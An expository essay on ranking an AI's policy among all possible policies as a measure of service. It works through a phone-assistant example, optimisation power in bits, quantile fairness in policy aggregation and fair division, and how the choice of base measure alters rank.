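# Rank among all possible policies as a measure of how well an AI serves someone

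## What does it mean to rank an AI's behaviour against everything it could have done?

Rank among all possible policies measures how well an AI system serves a person. It is the share of the policies open to the system that this person would find worse than the one the system follows. At a rank of 0.9, for example, the person would find nine tenths of those policies worse. Versions of the measure appear in essays on how to quantify intelligence, in the testing of reinforcement learning (machine learning by trial and error with numerical rewards), and in work on how one AI should act for many people who want different things.

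The terms *state*, *action* and *policy* come from reinforcement learning. Suppose an AI assistant answers Nadia's phone. The *state* is the situation the assistant faces, here whether Nadia knows the caller's number. An *action* is something the assistant can do in that state, here put the call through, take a message or hang up. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in every state. "Take a message from everybody" is a policy, and so is "put known callers through, and for the rest, toss a coin between taking a message and hanging up". Much larger systems can be described the same way. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025), for example, treats a language model agent as a policy that maps inputs to a probability distribution over actions.

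Nadia's *reward function* assigns a number to each action in each state. Suppose that for a known caller she values being put through at 4, a message at 2 and a hang-up at 0. For an unknown caller the numbers are 0, 2 and 1, since she would rather lose such a call than take it. A policy's *expected return* is the average total reward it earns under her reward function. If an ordinary day brings one call of each kind, the expected return for that day is the sum of two of these numbers, one for each call. In more complex problems, an action also affects which states come next (a friend may stop ringing after two hang-ups), and the return adds up rewards over a long run, often with later rewards counting for less. Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, assume that a person prefers the policy with the higher expected return and is indifferent when the returns are equal.

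Leave out the coin-tossing for now, and the assistant has nine policies.

| Known caller | Unknown caller | Expected return | Policies that are worse | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| put through | message | 6 | 8 | 0.89 |
| put through | hang up | 5 | 7 | 0.78 |
| put through | put through | 4 | 5 | 0.56 |
| message | message | 4 | 5 | 0.56 |
| message | hang up | 3 | 4 | 0.44 |
| message | put through | 2 | 2 | 0.22 |
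| hang up | message | 2 | 2 | 0.22 |
| hang up | hang up | 1 | 1 | 0.11 |
| hang up | put through | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Taking a message from everybody earns 4. The list is short enough to find this policy's rank by counting. Five of the nine policies earn less, so its rank is 5/9, or about 0.56.

### What a rank depends on

To state the general definition, write Π for the *feasible set*, the policies that count as open to the AI. Write J(π) for the person's expected return from a policy π, and μ for the *base measure*, a weighting that fixes how much each group of policies counts, with the whole set weighing 1. Then

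rank(π) = μ({π′ in Π : J(π′) < J(π)}).

Every claim of rank needs all three of these, and changing any one of them can change the rank even if the AI's behaviour stays the same.

A policy's rank depends on which other policies are in the feasible set. If the assistant gains a fourth action, insulting the caller, which Nadia values at −5 in either state, there are sixteen policies, and the seven new ones are all worse than anything in the table. The rank of taking a message from everybody rises from 5/9 to 12/16, although that policy serves Nadia no better than before.

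"Could have done" is also ambiguous, because the phone system may permit policies that the assistant lacks the ability to follow. For example, the assistant may be unable to recognise a friend who rings from a borrowed phone, and then it cannot follow the rule "Put friends through, whatever number they use". *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* compares an agent's performance with what the agent would achieve by using its capabilities to the full, so an agent can get full marks on a task that it does not solve perfectly. If the feasible set similarly includes only policies the assistant is able to follow, rank tests whether the assistant does its best for Nadia. If the set includes everything the phone system permits, the assistant's limitations count against it too. That may be the more relevant number for Nadia, who misses the call either way.

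A policy has a rank only relative to a *stakeholder*, a person whose interests the AI's behaviour affects, and there is usually more than one. A friend who rings Nadia from a known number cares only about what happens to that call. For the friend, taking a message from everybody is better only than the three policies that hang up on known callers, so its rank is 3/9.

The base measure is easy to overlook in the table because each policy implicitly gets the same weight, one ninth. Equal weights seem natural for a short list of distinct rules, but the definition doesn't require them.

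Ties need a convention as well. Putting every call through also earns 4, so Nadia is indifferent between that and taking a message from everybody. The definition above does not count a tied policy, or the policy itself, as beaten. A looser definition counts every policy that is no better, which raises the rank from 5/9 to 7/9. Alamdari and colleagues use the strict version to describe the Borda count, a voting rule that scores an option by how many others rank below it. They use the looser one to define quantile fairness, which requires a policy's rank for every stakeholder to be at least some share q.

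In their setting, the convention for counting ties does no harm. They measure policies by volume, and the policies that tie with a given one form a flat slice, which has no volume. The exception, which they exclude, is a person who is indifferent between all policies. For that person, every policy would rank 0 on the strict count, which leaves out ties, and 1 on the loose count, which includes them. The convention also matters on a finite list, or with any base measure that gives positive weight to a single policy.

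### Why counting runs out

The number of policies that involve no chance is the number of actions raised to the power of the number of states, so it grows very quickly. Alamdari and colleagues try out their methods on a toy problem of inspecting five warehouses. With 243 states and 6 actions, it allows 6²⁴³ such policies, a number with 190 digits. That is too many to check one by one, but the share of policies worse than a given one is still a definite number, and a random sample would estimate it.

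Policies that involve chance raise a different problem, because counting how many are worse may not give a useful answer. Suppose we compare only policies for unknown callers that put the call through with some fixed probability p and otherwise take a message. Nadia wants p as low as possible, and the assistant uses 0.3. The better policies are those with p below 0.3, and the worse ones are those with p above it. Both groups are infinite, and they are the same size in the sense mathematicians use for infinite sets, because each better value p can be paired with the worse value 1 − 7p/3 with nothing left over. For example, 0 pairs with 1, and 0.15 pairs with 0.65.

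Measured by length, the worse policies fill 0.7 of the line from 0 to 1, so the rank is 0.7. Length is a measure in the mathematical sense, a rule that gives each group of policies a size so that the sizes of separate groups add up. Alamdari and colleagues use volume to rank policies in general. They describe each policy by how often it takes each action in each state, which turns the set of policies into a many-sided solid, the occupancy polytope. A policy's rank is then the probability that a policy drawn uniformly from this solid would be worse for the person. But nothing about Nadia or her phone makes length the right measure, and weighting the same values of p differently would give a different rank.

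Drawing a policy at random is different from following a random policy. An assistant that picks uniformly among its three actions on every call follows one particular policy, which earns Nadia 3 a day. Drawing from the feasible set gives a different policy each time, often one with definite habits, such as hanging up on nearly everyone. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* uses the uniformly random policy as a baseline, so an agent that does no better scores 0 and one that makes full use of its capabilities scores 1. This score places the agent on a scale of performance, but we can't work out from it what share of policies would do worse.

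### Optimisation power

The best-known early form of the idea had nothing to do with serving a particular person. Eliezer Yudkowsky (2008), in *Optimization*, wanted to quantify the power of a mind, or of anything else that steers events towards a goal. One of the examples is a Toyota Corolla. Of all the ways to arrange its roughly 10²⁹ atoms, hardly any make a car, and whoever built it must have hit a very small target. The proposal is to collect all the outcomes at least as good as the one achieved, by the preferences of the process in question, and divide their total size by the size of the whole space. A logarithm then turns that share into bits:

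bits of optimisation = −log₂(share of outcomes at least as good as the one achieved).

*Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) gives an example in which someone achieves the second best of eight possible outcomes. Two of the eight are at least that good, a share of 1/4, so the result scores −log₂(1/4) = 2 bits. The best outcome would have scored 3 bits and the worst 0. Each additional bit halves the share, so at 20 bits only about one in a million outcomes is at least as good.

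Bits and rank carry the same information. Yudkowsky counts the outcomes at least as good as the one achieved, which are the ones the strict rank leaves out. The share in the formula is therefore 1 − rank, and the number of bits is −log₂(1 − rank). For Nadia's assistant, taking a message from everybody scores 1.17 bits, and the best of the nine policies scores 3.17. The conversion stretches the top of the scale, so ranks of 0.99 and 0.999999, which look almost alike, become 6.6 and 19.9 bits.

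However, a policy only makes some outcomes more likely than others, and an ordering of outcomes alone doesn't determine whether a safe middling result is better than a gamble between the best and the worst. *Optimization* uses a utility function to give each outcome a number for how good it is, then counts the possible plans whose expected utility is at least as high as the chosen plan's. This count is effectively a rank among policies. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* instead averages the bits of the outcomes an action may lead to, so an even gamble between the best and the worst of eight outcomes scores 1.5 bits no matter how terrible the worst one is. Counting plans seems better for judging how well an AI serves a person, because a terrible outcome lowers a plan's expected utility and therefore its rank.

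A few years later, Dabney (2014) defined a version for reinforcement learning in *Adaptive Step-Sizes for Reinforcement Learning*. A policy's "policy percentile" is the probability that a policy sampled from the possible ones earns a lower expected return. Returns on different tasks come in different units, and Dabney wanted a common scale for comparing learning algorithms across tasks.

### A million random tries

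People often explain the bits by saying that a one-in-a-million result would take a million random tries to match. Stuart Armstrong (2012), in *How to measure optimisation power*, asked what exactly a million random tries means. (Armstrong also complained that the measure tracks how hard a solution is to find and not how good it is, which is a separate worry.)

*Measuring Optimization Power* (2008), Yudkowsky's second post on the subject, gives the example of shuffling the letters of a book to get a play as good as Shakespeare's, which would take far more than a trillion shuffles. If each try is instead a draft by a competent playwright, far fewer tries are needed to get the same play. The figure in bits therefore depends on the way of trying as well as the play, and it can't be calculated until someone specifies the way of trying. A commenter on the post objected that the number seems to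 depend more on the size of the problem space than on anything else. The example of Nadia's assistant supports this, since adding insults to the list of actions raises the best policy from 3.17 bits to 4.

Yudkowsky replied, in effect, that the measure should describe how probable each outcome is when no optimisation is going on. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* builds this in as a "default distribution", one's beliefs about what happens if the agent does not act or takes some default action. A commenter there answered that figuring out the default is "the entire problem, basically", which seems right, or nearly so. For Nadia's phone, the absence of optimisation might mean an assistant that presses buttons at random, or whatever answering machine she would otherwise have bought. The definition works equally well with either and doesn't help us choose between them.

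### Possible policies and existing ones

An AI's rank usually means its place among existing systems, or how it compares with human professionals. *Active Offline Policy Selection* (2021) reports a rank of this kind. It aims to pick a good policy from K candidates, and the pick's rank runs from 1 (the best candidate) to K (the worst). Nadia could rank four assistants on the market in the same way. The candidates are given in advance, so she doesn't need a theory of what else could have been on the list.

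Jordan, Chandak and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Performance of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, deliberately chose to compare algorithms with existing systems instead of possible policies. They liked Dabney's percentile because it scales a score by how hard the score is to reach. But somebody has to specify the set of policies, and when that set is large, most of its members do badly, which pushes every score towards 1. They instead compare an algorithm's result with the results that other algorithms get on the same task. These are all algorithms that somebody has built and can run, but they still need weights. Jordan and colleagues set the weights through a two-player game, in which one player picks an algorithm to score well and the other picks the task and the reference algorithm that make it score badly.

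An assistant's rank among products on the market can differ greatly from its rank among all possible policies. It might be the worst of the four on the market and still beat nearly every possible way of handling Nadia's phone, most of which no company would think of selling. It might also be the best of the four and still rank well below the best possible policy. A better competitor can lower its market rank overnight, but its rank among possible policies changes only if the feasible set, Nadia's preferences or the base measure changes.

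## Why measure service by rank instead of by utility?

Nadia's expected return already orders the nine policies, so the policy with the highest return also has the highest rank. If the assistant served only her, using rank would change how people report its performance but not what it should do. The two measures can lead to different choices when several people share an AI and want different things from it. Choosing a policy then requires weighing one person's returns against another's. The usual method is to add them up, but the sum depends on the units used for each person's returns, and nobody has a good way to set those units.

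### The argument from scale

Few people write down a reward function, but one can be inferred through inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program observes a person's behaviour and searches for rewards that would make it the best available. Suppose the program infers that, when an unknown caller rings, Nadia values putting the call through at 0, taking a message at 2 and hanging up at 1. Rewards of 0, 20 and 10 would explain her behaviour just as well, and so would 5, 7 and 6. If a reward function R fits, then aR + b also fits, for any positive a and any b. Alamdari and colleagues point out that no amount of observation can distinguish between such functions.

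Adding two people's utilities is risky because the result depends on the scale used for each person. Suppose a courier rings Nadia from an unknown number. Nadia values having her assistant take a message at 2, hang up at 1 and put the call through at 0, while the courier values being put through at 1.5 and anything else at 0. Taking a message has the highest total, at 2, so an assistant that maximises the total does that. If the courier's numbers are doubled, the courier's preferences and choices stay the same, but putting the call through now has a total of 3, so the assistant does that instead.

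Adding a constant to the courier's rewards does less harm, because every policy gains the same amount and the policy with the best total stays the same. But the constant can change who has the lowest return, and so change whom a rule that helps that person would help.

Multiplying a person's utility J by a positive number a, or adding a constant b, doesn't change how they rank policies, because aJ(π′) + b is less than aJ(π) + b exactly when J(π′) is less than J(π). So a person who multiplies all their stated rewards by ten gains influence when utilities are added up, but not when only ranks are used. Lying about the order of one's preferences may still help. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that no reasonable voting rule prevents this, and Alamdari and colleagues conjecture that something similar holds for choosing policies.

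Economists have studied for decades how to combine people's utilities without a common unit. *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?* (2024) tabulates which ways of combining them are possible under different assumptions. Adding utilities requires that a unit mean the same for everyone, and helping the worst-off requires that levels of utility be comparable. If people's utilities are not comparable at all, Arrow's impossibility theorem applies, and no rule satisfies a short list of reasonable-looking conditions, one of which is that the choice between two options should not depend on what people think of a third.

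Rank does not meet that condition. When the assistant gained the ability to insult callers, the ranks of its other policies rose. Rank still compares people with each other, but by the convention that beating 60% of the policies counts the same no matter whose preferences are used to rank them. Unlike a sum of returns, this convention requires a feasible set and a base measure.

Measuring by rank also discards information. Doubling the courier's rewards might only change the unit, or it might mean that the courier has twice as much at stake, perhaps because the parcel contains medicine. Rank is the same in both cases. That seems right if the numbers come only from watching each person separately, since we couldn't tell the cases apart that way. But if we know something about the stakes, such as that a missed delivery would put somebody in hospital, ignoring it is hard to defend.

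A more technical problem is that behaviour often determines even less than the argument requires. Suppose the program sees only Nadia's best policy, which is to put known callers through and take messages from the rest. This policy is best for her whether a message from a known caller is worth 2 or 3.5. If it is worth 2, taking a message from everybody beats five of the nine policies, but if it is worth 3.5, taking a message from everybody earns 5.5 and beats seven. Her best policy therefore doesn't determine the rank, and the program would need to see her choose among worse options. For example, it could ask her to choose between a certain message and a coin toss that either puts the call through or loses it. Alamdari and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming that the program has inferred the rewards accurately.

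### A lottery as the benchmark

The standard that Alamdari and colleagues apply to policies comes from research on dividing goods. In *Fair Division via Quantile Shares*, Babichenko, Feldman and colleagues (2023) study how to divide goods that can't be cut up, such as a house, a car and a piano left to several heirs. An older standard, the proportional share, requires that each of n people get at least 1/n of what all the goods together are worth to them. If two heirs have only a piano to divide, one of them gets nothing, so no division can meet this standard, even if the required fraction is lowered.

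Babichenko and colleagues compare each person's bundle with a lottery that gives each item to one of the n people, chosen uniformly at random. They call a bundle q-quantile fair to a person if, with probability at least q, the person likes it at least as much as what the lottery would give them. Checking this requires only the person's ranking of bundles. Ties count in the bundle's favour, as in the looser definition of rank.

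If extra items never make a bundle worse, one can promise everybody, whatever they want, a q of at most (1 − 1/n)ⁿ⁻¹, where n is the number of people. To see why, suppose they all want the same n − 1 items and have no use for anything else. At least one person gets none of those items. The lottery would have left that person with none of them with probability (1 − 1/n)ⁿ⁻¹, so their bundle is as good as the lottery's only that often. The limit is 1/2 for two people and 4/9 for three, and it falls towards 1/e, about 0.37, as the group grows.

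Suppose each of n people vetoes the allocations they like least, up to but not including 1/n of all allocations. Together they can't veto everything, so at least one allocation survives. This means q = 1/n is always possible, which gives a lower limit. For two people, the lower and upper limits are both 1/2. For a hundred people, the lower limit is 0.01 and the upper limit is 0.37.

Babichenko and colleagues narrowed it using the Erdős Matching Conjecture, which is about how many sets of a fixed size can be drawn from a larger set before some n of them must share no elements with one another. Suppose each person lists every bundle they would accept. A fair allocation exists if one can pick a bundle from each list without using any item twice, which should be possible if the lists are long enough. A "rainbow" version of the conjecture, with a separate list for each person, gives the length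 needed. If this version is true, then q = 1/(2e), about 0.18, is possible for any number of people.

The conjecture isn't needed in some special cases. If a bundle is worth the sum of its items, any q below 0.14/e (about 0.05) works in large groups. If each person has use for only one item, any q below 1/e works. With chores instead of goods, no constant q works for groups of every size.

Jain, Mizgerd and Ravichandran (2026), in *Thinned Quantile Shares Are Universally Feasible*, raised the conditional result to 1/e, which matches the upper limit. The conjecture was still open when they wrote, in May 2026. They also changed the lottery to prove a result that holds for all preferences and doesn't depend on the conjecture. In their thinned lottery, each item reaches a given person with probability c/n instead of 1/n, as if most items were removed before the draw. For a small enough c, the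 items can be divided so that each person's bundle has probability e⁻ᶜ of being at least as good as a random one from the thinned lottery. This works for groups of any size when c = 1/250, which makes e⁻ᶜ about 0.996.

A guarantee of 0.996 against the thinned lottery is weaker than a guarantee of 1/e, about 0.37, against the ordinary lottery. Suppose ten people are dividing a hundred identical items. In the thinned lottery, a given person gets each item with probability 1/2,500, so they get nothing about 96% of the time, and a single item is enough to meet the 0.996 standard. To meet the 1/e standard with the ordinary lottery, a person needs nine items. Jain and colleagues prove that the thinned guarantee is never stronger than the ordinary one, whatever the person's preferences over bundles. Readers therefore need to know which lottery a quantile refers to before they can interpret it.

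### Policies as points in a solid

Alamdari and colleagues replace allocations with policies, and the lottery with a uniform draw from the occupancy polytope. Each point in this solid is a list of *occupancies*, where d(s, a) is the share of the time that the AI spends in state s taking action a. (In another version, early steps count for more than late ones.)

Nadia's phone has two states and three actions, so a policy has six occupancies. If half the calls come from known numbers, the three occupancies for known callers add up to 1/2, and so do the three for unknown callers. The policy of taking a message from everybody has occupancy 1/2 for "known caller, message", 1/2 for "unknown caller, message", and 0 for the other four. We can also recover the policy from its occupancies, because the probability of an action in a state is its occupancy divided by the total for that state.

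A list of numbers has to meet a few conditions to be the occupancies of some policy. None of them can be negative, and together they add up to 1. The time spent in each state also has to match the flow into it:

Σₐ d(s, a) = Σ d(s′, a′) · P(s′, a′, s),

where P(s′, a′, s) is the probability that action a′ in state s′ leads to state s, and the sum on the right runs over all states and actions. All these conditions are linear. The points that satisfy them form a solid with flat sides and no dents, so the straight line between any two of its points stays inside.

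A policy's expected return per step is

J(π) = Σ d(s, a) · R(s, a).

Taking a message from everybody gives ½ · 2 + ½ · 2 = 2 per call, or 4 for a day with two calls, as before. Return is linear in the occupancies because the rewards are fixed coefficients, so a point halfway between two policies' occupancies has a return halfway between theirs. Return is not generally linear in the step probabilities. For example, if a friend stops ringing after two hang-ups in a row, the chance of losing the friend depends on the square of the probability of a hang-up.

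Because returns are linear, all the policies that give Nadia the same return lie on a flat slice through the solid. The slice through the AI's own policy separates the worse policies from the better ones, and the policy's rank is the share of the solid's volume on the worse side.

### One policy that beats 37% for everybody

In 1960 Branko Grünbaum proved that any flat cut through the centroid of a convex solid in d dimensions leaves at least (d/(d+1))ᵈ of the volume on each side. The centroid is the average position of all the solid's points. The guaranteed share is 1/2 for a line segment, 4/9 for a triangle, and 27/64 (about 0.42) for a solid in three dimensions. It falls as d grows but never goes below 1/e.

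Alamdari and colleagues apply the theorem to the occupancy polytope. Because the polytope is convex, its centroid lies inside it and gives the occupancies of an actual policy. For any stakeholder, the policies they like exactly as much as the centroid policy form a slice that cuts the polytope through its centroid. By Grünbaum's theorem, at least 1/e of the volume lies on the side the stakeholder likes less, so the stakeholder prefers the centroid policy to at least 1/e of all policies.

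The construction of the centroid did not use that person's rewards. Another stakeholder's rewards would cut the solid in a different direction, but still through the centroid, so the same bound would apply. The guarantee therefore holds for all stakeholders at once, and it does not weaken as their number grows.

If ℓ is the number of states times the number of actions, the polytope has at most ℓ − 1 dimensions, and the guaranteed share is ((ℓ − 1)/ℓ)^(ℓ−1). This is the same formula as the upper limit for dividing goods, with ℓ in place of the number of people, but here it doesn't depend on any conjecture. It helps that an AI can mix policies. Two people who want the same kind of call handled differently can each have their way half the time, whereas an indivisible good such as a piano can't be split between two heirs. The guarantee also holds for dislikes, because Grünbaum's theorem applies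 to both sides of the cut.

The centroid policy for Nadia's phone picks each of the three actions with probability 1/3 on every call. Her rewards for each kind of call are evenly spaced, so exactly half the polytope is worse for her than this policy, and its rank is 0.5. In other problems, the centroid policy doesn't always choose actions uniformly at random. For example, suppose there are two rooms, and a robot can either stay in its current room or move to the other. Its occupancy polytope is a triangle, with corners at "always in the first room", "always in the second room" and "always moving". Averaging the corners gives a policy that stays put two thirds of the time.

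The centroid is a crude way to serve people because it ignores what they want. Even if all the stakeholders agreed on the best policy, the centroid could be far from it. Alamdari and colleagues note that a policy might exist that ranks at 0.99 for everyone, and they give an algorithm to look for it.

### Raising the guarantee

The algorithm looks for the largest q such that some policy ranks at q or higher for every stakeholder. It first tests a value, say q = 1/2, by finding the return that exactly half the polytope fails to exceed for each stakeholder. A policy passes for a stakeholder if its return is at least that threshold. Because returns are linear, each threshold adds a linear condition on the occupancies. A linear program, a standard method for problems with linear conditions, can quickly check whether any part of the polytope meets all of them.

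If something is left, the algorithm tries 3/4; otherwise, it tries 1/4. Each test halves the range in which the best q can lie, so ten tests find it to within 0.001.

Many policies may reach the best q. Among them, the algorithm picks the one with the highest total return, so no other policy is better for someone without being worse for someone else. Although this step adds up returns, doubling someone's rewards still makes no difference, because Alamdari and colleagues first rescale the returns so that each person's worst policy gets 0 and best policy gets 1.

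The algorithm is slow because it has to measure volumes in many dimensions to find the thresholds. Randomised methods can approximate these volumes in a reasonable time.

Alamdari and colleagues adapt several other rules from voting theory in the same way, including the proportional veto core, which lets a group block policies in proportion to its size. The Borda rule picks the policy with the highest total of ranks. An approval rule sets a bar, such as 0.9, and picks a policy that ranks above it for as many people as possible. Alamdari and colleagues prove that finding such a policy is NP-hard for any bar above 7/8, so no fast method solves the problem in every case unless P = NP. Raising the lowest rank is much easier once the thresholds are known. It also does reasonably well by the Borda rule. If a policy has a rank of at least q for each of n people, its total is at least qn. No policy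 can have a total above n, so this one achieves at least a share q of the best possible total.

### Three people and three restaurants

The bound of 1/e comes from the worst case, which a small example illustrates. An assistant orders lunch for Ana, Ben and Chloe from one of three restaurants, so there is one state with three actions. A policy is three probabilities that add up to 1, so the set of policies is a triangle.

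Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe each dislike a different restaurant and don't mind the other two. The assistant splits its orders equally among the three restaurants. For Ana, a policy is worse than this if it orders from the restaurant she dislikes with a probability above 1/3. Those policies fill a smaller triangle in one corner of the full triangle, with sides 2/3 as long and therefore 4/9 of the area. The equal split ranks at 4/9 for Ana, and by symmetry for Ben and Chloe.

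No other policy does better for all three of them. Any policy must give some restaurant a probability p of at least 1/3, and for the person who dislikes that restaurant, the policy's rank is (1 − p)², which is at most 4/9. The theorem's bound for ℓ = 3 is also 4/9, so the bound can't be improved.

Now suppose that each of them likes one restaurant and doesn't care about the other two. For Ana, a policy is worse than the equal split if it orders from her favourite with a probability below 1/3. Such policies fill everything outside the corner triangle, so the equal split ranks at 5/9. Again, no policy does better for all three, but the guarantee is now above the theorem's bound.

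Alamdari and colleagues use an example of this kind to prove that their bound is the best possible, but the example contains an error in both the preprint and the published version. Each person gets a reward of 1 for one action and 0 for the rest, which is the case of likes. They then measure the share of policies that are at least as good as the equal split, but quantile fairness is defined by the share that are no better. With likes and ℓ actions, the equal split ranks at 1 − ((ℓ − 1)/ℓ)^(ℓ−1) for everyone, which is at least 1/2 and rises towards 0.63 as ℓ grows. The theorem is correct, and replacing likes with dislikes fixes the example.

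The equal split ranks lower for Ana when it gives her what she wants more often. If she dislikes one restaurant, she gets an acceptable lunch two days out of three, and the split ranks at 4/9. If she has one favourite, she gets it one day out of three, and the split ranks at 5/9. This is because most policies in the triangle give any particular restaurant a fairly low probability, which suits a person with one dislike and disappoints a person with one favourite. The equal split is therefore worse than most policies for the first person and better than most for the second.

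### The warehouse experiment

Alamdari and colleagues tested the rules on a toy warehouse-inspection problem. Each of five warehouses is in a normal, risky or incident stage, and at each step an inspector visits at most one. A visit returns the warehouse to normal. Unvisited warehouses move from normal to risky, or from risky to incident, with probabilities drawn between 0.5 and 0.8.

Each stakeholder cares about certain warehouses and loses points when the inspector leaves an incident there unattended. The penalty is between 100 and 250 points, multiplied by a personal scale factor drawn at random. The factor ranges from 0.25 to the number of people, so in a group of ten, one person's penalties can be 40 times as large as another's. Everyone loses 1 point for each inspection.

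The study compared the approval, Borda and max-quantile rules, the last of which makes the lowest rank as high as possible, with a utilitarian rule, which maximises the total return, and an egalitarian rule, which maximises the lowest return. In one setting, each of five people cared about a different warehouse. In the other, ten people each cared about a random selection of warehouses. The results are averages over ten randomly generated problems.

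To score the policies, the study put each person's returns on a scale from their worst policy to their best. The Gini index measures inequality, and 0 means everyone does equally well. Nash welfare is the geometric mean of the returns, so it is low if anyone does very badly.

| Rule | Gini, 5 people | Nash, 5 people | Gini, 10 people | Nash, 10 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian | 0.286 | 0.221 | 0.213 | 0.466 |
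| Utilitarian | 0.439 | 0.050 | 0.202 | 0.574 |
| Approval, bar at 0.8 | 0.123 | 0.519 | 0.135 | 0.674 |
| Approval, bar at 0.9 | 0.079 | 0.529 | 0.126 | 0.675 |
| Borda | 0.023 | 0.536 | 0.103 | 0.680 |
| Max-quantile | 0.019 | 0.536 | 0.063 | 0.647 |

The utilitarian rule gets the highest total by almost ignoring one person. The egalitarian rule isn't much fairer, presumably because somebody with a large scale factor has very negative returns, looks worst off and gets most of the inspections. All four rank-based rules do better on both measures. The Borda and max-quantile rules are practically tied with five people, but max-quantile gives more equal results with ten. Its Nash welfare is then a little lower than Borda's, but the difference is not much larger than the standard error of either figure.

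This is good evidence that arbitrary scales can do real damage, but weaker evidence that rank is the remedy. The experiment multiplies people's rewards by random factors and then scores the outcomes in a way that removes those factors, so rules that use the raw numbers were likely to lose. The comparison leaves out a rule that would have been harder to beat, which is to rescale each person's returns between their worst and best before adding them up. This also cancels the factors.

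The ranks are also estimates. Measuring volumes exactly would have taken too long, so Alamdari and colleagues drew 500,000 random policies, calculated everyone's return from each, and fitted an S-shaped curve to estimate what share of policies falls below any given return. Drawing and evaluating the policies took up to two hours per problem, and each rule then took less than ten minutes. The researchers do not say in either version of the paper how they drew the policies.

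If policies were drawn uniformly from the occupancy polytope, the curve would estimate rank by volume, which is the measure the theorem uses. Drawing action probabilities at random, separately in each of the 243 states, would be simpler but would generally weight the policies differently, so the curve would estimate rank by another base measure. The max-quantile rule would then maximise a different quantity, and the 1/e guarantee may not apply to it. The Gini and Nash figures would still describe the resulting policies correctly, since they depend only on returns.

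Even a uniform sample of policies gives little information about the very top of the scale. If an optimised policy beats all 500,000 random ones, its estimated rank depends on the shape of the fitted curve, because there are no sampled policies in that range to check the curve against.

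## Does the rank change when the same behaviours are described differently?

How Alamdari and colleagues drew their 500,000 random policies could matter a great deal. The number of policies that do better than a given assistant can differ by a factor of thousands between two natural ways of drawing them. An example small enough to work out by hand shows why.

Suppose Nadia's assistant also files her expense claims. The form has ten pages, and on each page the assistant either enters the right information or makes a mistake. Any mistake voids the claim and ends the task. The assistant gets 10% of claims through. Nadia cares only about whether a claim goes through, so her expected return from a policy is its success rate.

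A policy for this task consists of ten probabilities, p₁ to p₁₀, one for getting each page right once the assistant reaches it. The success rate is their product. An assistant that succeeds 10% of the time might get each page right with probability 0.794, or it might fill in nine pages perfectly and get the last one right one time in ten. Nadia is indifferent between the two, so they have the same rank under any base measure.

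### Five descriptions, five ranks

The most direct description is the list of ten page probabilities. If we draw each one separately and uniformly between 0 and 1, the base measure is ordinary volume in a ten-dimensional cube. To find the share of policies that succeed more than 10% of the time, it helps to take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. When p is uniform, −ln p has the same distribution as the wait for a bus, if buses come at random and at an average of one a minute. A policy beats the assistant if its ten waits add up to less than ln 10, or about 2.30 minutes. That means ten buses have to come in a period that usually brings two or three. Writing L for ln 10, the probability is

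1 − e^(−L) · (1 + L + L²/2! + … + L⁹/9!) ≈ 0.000145.

So about one policy in 6,900 does better, and the assistant's rank is 99.985%.

If we count only policies that involve no chance, as in the table of phone policies, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024. Each of them always gets a given page right or always gets it wrong, and only one ever completes a claim. The assistant beats the other 1,023, so its rank is 99.9%. Its rank would be the same whether it succeeded 1% or 99% of the time.

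Most of these 1,024 policies differ only in what they would do on pages they never see. For example, 512 of them get the first page wrong, and Nadia could never tell those apart. *Robust Reward Design for Markov Decision Processes* (2024) includes a proof that deterministic policies have the same occupancies if they differ only in states they never visit. By that standard there are eleven behaviours: a mistake on one of the ten pages, or a completed claim. The assistant beats ten of them, so its rank is 90.9% if all eleven count equally.

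Now suppose that the assistant can't tell which page it is on, so it gets every page right with the same probability p. Müller and Montúfar (2021) call such a system a blind controller in *The Geometry of Memoryless Stochastic Policy Optimization in Infinite-Horizon POMDPs*. Its success rate is p¹⁰, which equals 10% when p is 0.794. If p is uniform between 0 and 1, the rank of that success rate is 79.4%. The feasible set is smaller under this description because it excludes policies that are more careful on some pages than on others, but it still allows every success rate from 0 to 1.

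The last description is the occupancy polytope. In a task that only moves forward, a state's occupancy is the probability of reaching it. *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026) proves this one layer at a time. The occupancy for "page 3, mistake" is the probability that the claim fails on page 3, and the occupancy for "page 3, right" is the total probability of all the later endings. Every occupancy is a sum of ending probabilities, so we can measure volume using the eleven ending probabilities instead. These can be any eleven non-negative numbers that add up to 1, so their possible values form the ten-dimensional counterpart of a triangle.

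The policies with a success rate of at least 10% fill a smaller copy of this solid in one corner, with edges 0.9 times as long. In ten dimensions, the copy has 0.9¹⁰ of the volume, or 34.9%, so the assistant's rank is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65.1%.

| Base measure | Rank of the assistant | Average success rate of the policies | Success rate needed to beat 99% of policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent uniform page probabilities | 99.985% | 0.1% | 1.6% |
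| 1,024 deterministic policies, equally weighted | 99.9% | 0.1% | anything above 0 |
| Eleven endings, equally weighted | 90.9% | 9.1% | impossible |
| One uniform probability shared by all pages | 79.4% | 9.1% | 90.4% |
| Volume of the occupancy polytope | 65.1% | 9.1% | 36.9% |

The assistant fails nine claims out of ten in every row. But a company that advertised it as better than 99.98% of possible policies and a critic who replied that a third of possible policies are better could both be telling the truth, because they could be using different rows.

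The last column shows how often a claims assistant would have to succeed if a regulator required it to be "better than 99% of policies". With independent page probabilities, one success in sixty would be enough. By occupancy volume, it would need to succeed more than one time in three, and with a shared probability, nine times in ten. If the eleven endings count equally, even a perfect assistant would fail, because it beats only ten of the eleven.

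No description is always the strictest. Volume gives this assistant the lowest rank, but a shared probability requires a much higher success rate to beat 99% of policies. The order also depends on the form's length. With a hundred pages and the same 10% success rate, the shared probability gives a rank of 97.7% and volume gives 99.997%.

The average success rate is exactly 1/11 in each of the last three rows, but the ranks are 90.9%, 79.4% and 65.1% because rank depends on how the policies are spread around that average. With a shared probability, half of all policies succeed less than 0.1% of the time, and a few very good ones pull the average up. By volume, the median policy succeeds 6.7% of the time, much closer to the assistant's 10%.

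### Why early mistakes count for less by volume

Of the descriptions that cover all policies involving chance, independent page probabilities and occupancy volume give the most different ranks. About 73 of 500,000 policies drawn by page probability would beat the assistant, compared with about 174,000 of 500,000 drawn uniformly from the occupancy polytope.

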